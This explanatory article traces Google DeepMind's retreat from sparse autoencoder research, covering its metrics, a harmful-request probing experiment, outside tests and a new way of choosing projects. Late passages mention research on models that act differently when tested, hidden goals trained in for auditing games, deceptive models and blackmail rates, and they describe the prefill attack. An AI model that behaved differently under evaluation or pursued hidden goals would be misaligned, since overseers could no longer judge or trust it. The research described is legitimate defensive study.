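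GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the cost was modest for a large AI company in 2024. It was still high for an interpretability project with no product attached, and Google released the results for free. Any pressure the company put on its researchers that year did not stop them from doing expensive basic science.

Google DeepMind's team continued to release sparse autoencoders after announcing its turn to a pragmatic approach. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, came out less than three weeks later, on 19 December 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the suite as covering models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and combining sparse autoencoders with transcoders, related networks that help researchers trace how a model's representations lead to its behaviour.

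### Sparsity against reconstruction

For all these comparisons, researchers trained several autoencoders of each design with different values of $\lambda$, then plotted sparsity against accuracy. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of active latents per token. They judged a design better if it was more accurate at every level of sparsity.

For accuracy, the Gated SAE paper used "loss recovered". Researchers run the language model with its activations at one location replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They then compare this damage with what happens when they replace the activations with zeros:

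$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's average prediction loss, where lower is better. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

An autoencoder's loss recovered score depends heavily on its location in the model. Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model, has a loss of 2.54. Replacing the residual stream (the running total that carries information from layer to layer) with zeros after layer 20 raises the loss to 19.59. An autoencoder there that added 0.1 to the loss, which means the model would give the correct next token roughly 10% less probability, would score 99.4%. Replacing the output of the same layer's MLP (a block that adds its result to the residual stream) with zeros raises the loss only to 2.69, so an autoencoder there that added the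 same 0.1 would score 31%. The team recognised this flaw and reported the raw increase in loss in its later papers.

An autoencoder could also score better without finding more concepts. In a larger dictionary, a latent often splits into several specialised ones. Lieberum and colleagues thought the sparsity penalty might encourage this, because using one latent for a common combination of features is sparser than using a separate latent for each feature. Interpretability ratings were an imperfect check. When the team had a language model explain latents and then predict their activity from the explanations, even a randomly initialised autoencoder scored clearly above zero, though far below the trained ones.

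### The team's later criticism

In December 2025 Google DeepMind acknowledged "significant tactical errors" in this work and judged that the team would have progressed faster by measuring success on practical tasks. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what level of error would be good enough or what a smaller error would let researchers do with the autoencoder.

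The team had taken up sparse autoencoders because they might provide an interpretable description of any activation. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, by its own account, it learned little about whether this was possible. That period ended in April 2024, the month it posted Gated SAEs. The team did learn that the method did not break down when researchers applied it to frontier models. But the reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, and some of it was meaningful content, because larger dictionaries picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error.

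The researchers had seen much of the problem at the time. The Gated SAE paper warned that interpretable latents might not be useful, and the 2024 progress update described L0 and loss recovered as "cheap metrics". The update also reported a practical experiment in which steering vectors built from latents sometimes, but not always, worked better than ordinary ones. In his list of open problems for Gemma Scope, Nanda asked other researchers to try sparse autoencoders on real tasks against fair baselines. The team's mistake was mostly in its priorities, because it improved the method twice and trained hundreds of autoencoders before it had good evidence that the method was useful.

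Scientific results may not fully explain the change of direction. Sparse autoencoders were still improving on the older measure, reconstruction scores, when the team lost confidence in them. They looked disappointing only once the team gave more weight to practical tasks. The team had a good scientific reason for this shift, since it could not answer the question it cared about from reconstruction scores. But a team that expected AGI soon or felt pressure to help with products would also have had reason to make the same choice.

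## The in-house test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Shah, Nanda and colleagues reported an experiment on whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests unlike those in the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe performed better. They published the work as a set of informal write-ups because they did not think it suited a paper.

### The prediction

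Researchers cannot check an autoencoder's latents against the true concepts inside a language model, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Smith and colleagues thought the latents had far more structure than chance would produce. But anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website that shows which latents respond to a text, would find that many of them did not quite fit any clear description. Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether a model has a single set of true concepts to find.

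They decided to judge the autoencoders by what people could do with them. They reasoned that a tool that will one day help with something as hard as recognising a deceptive model should already make something new possible. They wanted an objectively scored task that people outside interpretability cared about and where autoencoders might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, meaning prompts that differ in kind from the training examples.

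The expected edge came from sparsity. A dense linear probe, with its roughly 3,500 weights, can pick up many faint quirks of its training data. A $k$-sparse probe uses only $k$ latents from the autoencoder's dictionary:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} v_i f_i$$

Here $s$ is the prompt's score, $S$ is the chosen set of $k$ latents, $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and training sets the weights $v_i$ and the constant $b$. With $k = 5$, the probe has only five weights. If the chosen latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, a probe this small has little room to fit quirks of the training data and should keep working when those quirks change. The researchers therefore predicted that sparse probes would generalise better than dense ones. They would also have been encouraged if a sparse probe had nearly matched the dense one while working differently.

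### The data and the probes

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For the OOD set, the team used AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that look toxic but are not, and chat data from inside Google.

Smith and colleagues made the task harder in two ways. They disguised some harmful prompts with text meant to get past a model's refusals, and labelled these prompts harmful whether or not the model complied. They also added instructions to some harmful text that made the whole request innocent, such as asking the model to count the words. The team trained the probes on four of the disguises and two of the innocent instructions, and held back two more of each for the OOD set. Where it had disguises of different strengths, it used the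 weaker ones for training. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (new prompts from the same sources) and 3,850 OOD examples.

The probes read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version tuned for conversation. Taking the highest value across the whole prompt generally worked best, but using only the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. The team suspects that the model gathers information about the request at that point.

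Early results with the Gemma Scope autoencoders were disappointing, and the team worried that the comparison was unfair. Those autoencoders had trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the chat model's replies, so they might have missed concepts specific to conversation. The team trained new autoencoders from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, so the team used the fine-tuned versions, which needed less compute. It also tried adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, and resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning in case they all already represented other concepts. Neither made a clear difference to the probes.

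The team chose the $k$ latents either by ranking latents on how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless prompts, or by fitting a classifier with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero and then refitting it without the penalty on the remaining latents. The two methods gave similar results.

### What the probes achieved

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't require choosing a threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Suppose three harmful prompts score 6, 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 3 against 4), so the AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

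| Probe | On the training sources | On the OOD set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation | About 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best fine-tuned latent sometimes came close |
| Several latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Linear probe on the original autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0018 below the dense probe | 0.048 below |
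| Linear probe on the fine-tuned autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0024 below | 0.039 below |

Contrary to what Smith and colleagues had predicted, the sparse probes learned the training sources almost perfectly but lost accuracy on new ones, while the dense probe barely changed. Smith and colleagues are not quite consistent about how many latents it took to match the dense probe in distribution. They give about 20 in their summary, but report in their results section that five or more closed most of the gap. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

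The last two rows of the table are the most informative about the autoencoders. These probes were as dense as the ordinary one but read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so a shortage of latents in the probe cannot explain their lower scores. An AUROC 0.048 lower on unfamiliar sources means that about one pair in 20 comes out in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. On familiar sources, the AUROC was only 0.0018 lower. The information that the autoencoder discarded therefore mattered much more for prompts unlike those in the training set. An average reconstruction error, the kind of measure the team had spent 2024 improving, would not reveal this difference.

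The dense probe's success surprised the researchers too, because harmful intent had seemed complicated to detect with one direction. They expected that probes could already monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little compute, a use that Google later pursued in its products.

### How much the test could show

The dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 left even an excellent autoencoder at most 0.001 to gain. The prediction depended on the dense probe doing poorly on new data, and since it didn't, the experiment could not have shown the advantage the team was looking for without a harder task. The dense probe's near-perfect score does not explain why the sparse probes did worse, though, or why the reconstructions lost information.

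The autoencoders also helped the dense probe by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The latents exposed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before running the comparison. Without this cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the OOD set. The team admits that this tilts the result against autoencoders, but they think they could have found the problems in other ways, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simple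 baselines.

Such shortcuts are common in these datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that checking only whether a prompt ended in punctuation could separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Google DeepMind's probes learned harmfulness from HarmBench, whose prompts did not end in punctuation, so the probes could not have learned this shortcut.

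Other researchers have got much worse results with linear probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on others. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe that was 99.4% accurate on data from its training sources flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. They also had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, and the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. They concluded that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words.

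Wang and colleagues' result does not directly contradict the March result. They measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a probe that scores every harmful prompt below its threshold can still have a high AUROC if it ranks those prompts above the harmless ones. Their training data also lacked the innocent requests built around harmful text that Google DeepMind had included, which penalize a probe for relying on alarming words. But their result does suggest that the 0.999 figure depends heavily on carefully constructed training data, and that linear probes would not generally match it. This does little to strengthen the case for autoencoders, because the sparse probes were trained on the same data as Google DeepMind's linear probe and still did worse.

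AUROC can also flatter a detector. Among the systems that Llorente-Saguer tested was a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94, which caught only 30% of harmful prompts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. For the dense probe in the March experiment it is possible to work out a worst case. Let $t$ be the share of harmful prompts it catches at that 1% false-alarm rate. At stricter thresholds it catches no more than $t$, so the AUROC must fall short of 1 by at least $0.01(1-t)$. The actual shortfall is about 0.001, which gives

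$$0.01(1-t) \le 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge 0.9$$

So the probe catches at least about 90% of harmful prompts at that setting, which is very good. But if only one harmless prompt in 1,000 may trigger an alarm, the same calculation doesn't guarantee that the probe catches any harmful prompts. A company that screens a huge number of mostly harmless requests might well need a threshold that strict.

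### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, which is peculiar to the training examples, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training sources but not elsewhere. Noise was not the trouble here, because probes of both kinds did almost perfectly on new prompts from the familiar sources. The sparse probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations than the dense probe did. The authors give four possible reasons and guess that several of them apply:

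- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The labels depend partly on the values of whoever wrote the rules, and even a perfect autoencoder might need a great many latents to reproduce them.
- The concept may be simple, but the autoencoder may have learned its ingredients imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with whatever latents it has.
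- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as the real ones. A small set of latents would then be no safer than a large one.

Better training might fix imprecise latents and missing directions. The losses in the reconstruction and the improvement from chat data both suggest faults of this kind. If the dictionary represents spurious patterns too well, researchers could delete those latents by hand, although cleaning the dataset had already had much the same effect on every probe. It would be a bigger problem if harmful intent isn't simple, because an autoencoder could then work exactly as intended and still not provide the concepts that safety researchers want.

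Llorente-Saguer's measurements on small models give some support for this. Reading the same layer using every token or only the last one produced harm directions 73° apart on average, and both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a single harmful-intent concept that an autoencoder should have found.

In hindsight, the team behind the March post was no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher outside the team, went further in an exchange on X that he copied into the comments under the post. He argued that even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into human concepts, sparse probes might still generalise no better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only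 a few sensible concepts. He would have preferred a test in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He added that if plain baselines win, including probes used purely as classifiers, researchers should usually become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole.

Another reader raised a related problem in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues. An autoencoder might find a concept the model uses that overlaps heavily with harmful intent but isn't quite what people mean by it. The autoencoder would then score worse on human labels even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead of human labels, for example whether it is about to refuse.

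In the exchange that Marks copied, Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes work for this and autoencoders don't. He would have been happy if the autoencoders had done slightly worse than the dense probe. A large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

His reply works if the purpose of an autoencoder is to be useful. It is weaker if the purpose is the older one of reverse-engineering the model, because a dictionary that matched the model's concepts rather than the labellers' would then count as a success. The information lost in reconstruction is harder to excuse on either view, because a complete account of an activation should keep what a simple probe can find in the original.

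### What the team decided

The March decision was narrower than the December one. Smith and colleagues wrote that they would keep sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as one of their tools but were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving the autoencoders themselves. They did not expect SAEs or related methods such as transcoders to transform the field soon, and thought it plausible that these methods never would. They also suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

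The team called the experiment's results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Parallel studies of probing, unlearning and steering had also gone badly, and the few successes against fair baselines mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. The team found it worrying that good uses were so hard to find for a method that was supposed to be a large advance. In the exchange that Marks copied, Nanda also said that this result alone had not changed his mind, though he called it the more emotionally salient part of the evidence. Team members disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

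The same post reports that an extra penalty removed most of the overly frequent latents in the team's JumpReLU autoencoders, with only a modest increase in reconstruction error. The team had not tried the new version on probing or steering. When a reader questioned the principle behind the penalty, one author replied that they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with sparse autoencoders.

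Smith and colleagues were open to resuming work on autoencoders if someone found an especially promising direction or made real progress on the main faults. They advised other researchers to study why autoencoders fail on practical tasks and to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They themselves planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

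In December Google DeepMind said more bluntly that the original prediction "by and large seems to have been false". It still held that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset is better once researchers know what they want to study. The question-mark episode had already illustrated this distinction.

The experiment is the most direct evidence for the scientific explanation of the team's turn, because a prediction failed and the team cut back the research that depended on it. But the team had chosen to judge autoencoders by a practical task before it had the results, and the March post already contrasts a "pragmatic approach" to autoencoders with the ambition of finding a model's true units.

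## Other tests of sparse autoencoders

The March 2025 decision rested partly on what Smith and colleagues called "parallel external work", which covered probing, steering and unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). The three main studies appeared between October 2024 and February 2025. Members of Google DeepMind's team helped write two of them, so the work was only partly external.

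### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The paper appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It isn't a fully independent check on Nanda's team, because Nanda was the senior author, Rajamanoharan was a co-author, and the two lead authors did the work under Nanda in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers.

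For each task, the researchers trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents from the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. They compared these probes with five standard methods that work directly on the activations: logistic regression, regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training prompts), boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They replicated the core results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

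With this many methods, one will often score best by luck. So for each task they picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added the autoencoder probes to the candidates and repeated this. A useful new method should raise the test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

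Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little here because autoencoders lose information, but they hoped for an advantage where a dense probe has too little good data to learn from. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. On eight tasks with out-of-distribution test prompts, these probes often did worse than logistic regression.

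One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A language model had labelled the latent "mentions of living rooms", which was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the latent missed the French phrase.

The researchers also used a language model to rank the latents by relevance so they could drop the irrelevant ones. This is close to the test that Marks wanted, in which people decide which latents a classifier may use. Dropping them raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks, far less than it had fallen when the prompts changed. Spurious latents were therefore a smaller problem than latents that stopped working on new data, though three tasks are too few to settle Marks's question.

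Newer autoencoders were not clearly better either. Across eight designs, including Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU versions, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead authors Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels note that most practical tasks in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, also show no consistent improvement with newer designs. This supports the Google DeepMind team's later view that it had spent 2024 improving the wrong measure.

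Kantamneni and Engels wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines, and several times they thought they had found an advantage. Probes that read latents only at the last token of a prompt beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the researchers used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baselines were still reading only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to.

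### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the most independent of the three tests, *AxBench*. All but one of the researchers worked at Stanford University, though they thank Nanda for suggestions on selecting latents. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept should have had a matching latent. The supervised methods received 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

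The researchers tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether it could make Gemma 2 work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, as when a model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's question.

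| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against the autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting (asking the model) | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a new method from Wu and colleagues) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | |
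| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The gap between autoencoders and prompting was very large, but the gap with an ordinary steering vector was modest. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoders, so training on labelled data doesn't guarantee good steering.

Choosing the latent with labelled examples, instead of relying on its published label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the trouble with detection therefore came from the labels. Wu and colleagues also say this, explaining that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Even so, a classifier that counted words scored about the same (0.914).

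In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling latents, autoencoders came close to LoRA's steering performance on the same benchmark. This is a big improvement on 0.165 and suggests that the original test understated what the latents could do, but it would still leave autoencoders well behind prompting. The procedure also needs labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary, so they lose some of their appeal.

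### Unlearning

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Farrell and Lau did the project through MATS, and Conmy was at Google DeepMind. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a biosecurity benchmark. A model that guesses gets a quarter of these right on average, so they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

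They picked latents that were often active on hazardous text but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one became active, they set its strength to a fixed negative number. Setting it to zero, which would delete the concept from the activation, had no noticeable effect. In one example, the model kept its correct answer at zero and −5, began to shift away from it between −10 and −15, and had switched almost completely to a wrong answer by about −20.

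Farrell and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder method damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to damage its prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the way they are used would have to improve a great deal.

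It was also unclear whether the latents worked because of their meaning. To test this, the researchers kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B, as expected if the directions matter. On the older model it worked about as well as before, so the original latents may only have detected the topic there, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

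RMU was a fairly weak baseline. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who recovered a significant part of the "forgotten" knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. Like RMU, the autoencoder method leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Other researchers have continued with the approach in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

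### Results in favour of autoencoders

The most direct contrary evidence on probing comes from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, some using latents and others using raw activations. On test prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the latent-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. Google DeepMind later looked for this kind of advantage and did not find it.

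The result is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people rather than a language model. Bricken and colleagues also trained their autoencoders on extra biology text, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the findings come from a single dataset, and that the raw-activation classifier combined tokens in a way that worked poorly in their own tests. The "living room" latent also shows that autoencoders do not always work well with translation.

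Karvonen and colleagues had a clearer success with a narrow task, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns used in programming). According to Kantamneni and colleagues, switching off the relevant latents worked better than the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. This is evidence against the general claim that autoencoders do worse than other methods whenever researchers know what they want to change.

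Some other successes looked less impressive when researchers tried simpler methods. Autoencoders had helped remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Techniques based on autoencoders also seemed at first to be the best available for auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Marks, whose team ran such a game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning, was a good baseline too.

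Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, on detecting personal information, argues that the published tests may underestimate autoencoders because they mostly used clean labels and similar training and test data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the answer. The objection applies fairly well to *AxBench* but less well to the probing studies, since Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and both they and Google DeepMind tested on data unlike the training data.

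### Finding concepts and detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a distinction that explains much of this disagreement. They argue that autoencoders are weaker at tasks that start from a concept the researcher has already named, such as probing, steering and unlearning, and especially useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't named. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline without having a list of explanations in mind.

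There are good reasons to expect probes and prompting to do at least as well as sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe with enough labelled data should do at least as well on the original. Prompting is hard to beat for steering because developers have already trained language models to follow instructions. But a probe needs labels for a concept and a prompt needs its name, so neither method produces a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

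Their main example is hypothesis generation. Researchers train an autoencoder on a collection of texts and look for latents that predict some outcome, such as clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. A language model then describes those latents in words. For headlines, they included latents for protests, economic inequality and "how to" instructions. Movva was also an author of the hypothesis-generation study, so he is partly arguing for his own method.

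Their other example is Anthropic's work on what a model computes while it adds numbers or writes a poem. Here too, the researchers did not know beforehand which concepts they would find.

Simple methods can sometimes make the same discoveries as sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues used one dataset in which the task is to tell whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a text. An autoencoder latent that predicted the answer well responded mainly to punctuation, and the researchers found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation, so they could have found this flaw in the dataset without an autoencoder.

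A dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a result more favourable to autoencoders. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official label really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression could also expose such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This may be because the regression had learned from the wrong labels, while the autoencoder had learned its latents without any labels.

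Kantamneni and Engels still thought that finding such problems was the best current case for autoencoders. Neuronpedia's ready-made labels made the work much easier. A baseline probe also shows only the strongest pattern it has learned, so researchers using one might miss a flaw that was second or third in importance, whereas an autoencoder lists many patterns separately. Kantamneni and Engels suggested testing this by giving researchers a lot of interpretability work to do in a short time.

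The team's narrower conclusion holds up fairly well. For a known target with adequate labels, simpler methods usually match or beat autoencoders, and Wu and colleagues, who were not part of Google DeepMind, also found this. The case against autoencoders as tools for discovery is much weaker. But a list of surprising concepts can be useful and still have large gaps, so discovery alone would not achieve the older ambition of reverse-engineering, which requires a complete account of the model.

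### Matryoshka SAEs and Gemma Scope 2

One known fault of sparse autoencoders is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for animals and another for cats. A text about cats should activate both, but the sparsity penalty increases with each active latent. Training can reduce the penalty by building the general animal direction into the cat latent and leaving the animal latent inactive. The animal latent then responds to every animal except cats, so anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss cats without knowing it.

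Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda introduced in December 2024, address this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, training adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

If the animal latent is in the smallest dictionary and the cat latent is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary must describe cats without the cat latent, so training favors keeping the animal latent active. Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the eight designs they compared, and fixing absorption did not clearly improve probing.

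Google DeepMind used a version of this training for Gemma Scope 2, the collection it released in December 2025. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledges that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools and hopes that other researchers will find them useful. The technical paper also gives a scientific reason for the release: many researchers had recently begun to use autoencoders to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour, and the first Gemma Scope had encouraged good outside work.

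Like the first Gemma Scope, the release has autoencoders for three locations in each layer, but it covers both the base and chat versions of every model. It also includes transcoders, which approximate the computation of an MLP block instead of reconstructing a single activation. For four layers of each model, the team added dictionaries of up to about a million latents.

Some of the new tools span several layers, because a model may spread one concept across them. Crosscoders learn a single dictionary for the four selected layers, and cross-layer transcoders cover the whole network for the two smallest models. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computation, since a latent may need a direction for every later layer it helps to reconstruct. In a simple implementation, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the computation. The team reports that the engineering was harder than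 for the first Gemma Scope.

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so the team probably did most of this work after its decision to cut back. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company would fund only interpretability work it could use in its products.

The technical paper lists problems that the team hopes others will study, and the list reflects the team's change of view. The team is keen on circuit analysis and on using autoencoders to debug strange behaviour, and less keen on new autoencoder designs. It also wants practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple baselines. The paper's own evaluation mostly uses older measures, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, and does not compare autoencoders with probes or steering vectors.

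## How the interpretability team now chooses problems

The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures that revealed little about their usefulness. In December 2025 Google DeepMind published a procedure for choosing and running projects, which should help researchers catch such a mistake within weeks. The team recommends it to other interpretability researchers whose main aim is for AGI to go well.

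### From a theory of change to a task

The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a theory of change, an account of how a piece of research could help AGI go well.
2. Pick a North Star, a stepping-stone goal that would help if researchers reached it.
3. Find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward the North Star.
4. Try the simplest methods on that task, and add complexity only when they fail. The team calls this method minimalism.
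5. Keep checking that success on the task still means progress toward the North Star, and change the task if it doesn't.

Evaluation awareness is one example. The theory of change is that developers need to know how well aligned a future model is, and they can't find out if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. The North Star is therefore to stop models acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to remove this difference in a current model. A researcher who succeeds still has to check that the model has stopped reacting to tests, because the intervention might have changed its behaviour in some other way.

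Researchers need proxies because nobody has built the systems they worry about. Google DeepMind suggests judging a proxy task by imagining that you have solved it and asking whether you would then believe you were closer to the North Star. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this check because the team sees no clear North Star that it would help reach.

The idea of a proxy task is very close to what Sam Marks has called downstream tasks. The team added the North Star because an objective task can show that an insight is true without showing that it matters. The team chose the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task is not the real goal.

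In his December talk, Nanda described choosing projects as a series of filters. His team starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well and keeps what is on the critical path. It then narrows that work to problems where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, and finally to those it can study on today's models.

The team's comparative advantage covers more than mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers are used to working with activations, investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth, and testing several explanations when the right answer is unknown. The team used to want work that both used a model's internals and aimed at understanding, but now it accepts work that does either. A probe that flags a problem without explaining it qualifies, and so does reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to find out why it did something.

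A proxy task can also be a single prediction. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Google DeepMind insists that the prediction involve more than interpretability concepts. Showing that a latent affects the output and that its top examples look like evaluation awareness would be weak evidence. It is better to show that a vector built from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

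Researchers sometimes have to limit themselves to make a task realistic. For example, to imitate studying a superhuman AI whose outputs they could not judge, they might agree not to read the current model's outputs and only show them to a weaker model. Some problems have no good proxy yet, and the team would usually wait to work on them. One such problem is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, since nobody knows what those models will look like.

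### Simple methods first

The methods to try first include prompting, reading the chain of thought, linear probes, steering vectors and prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

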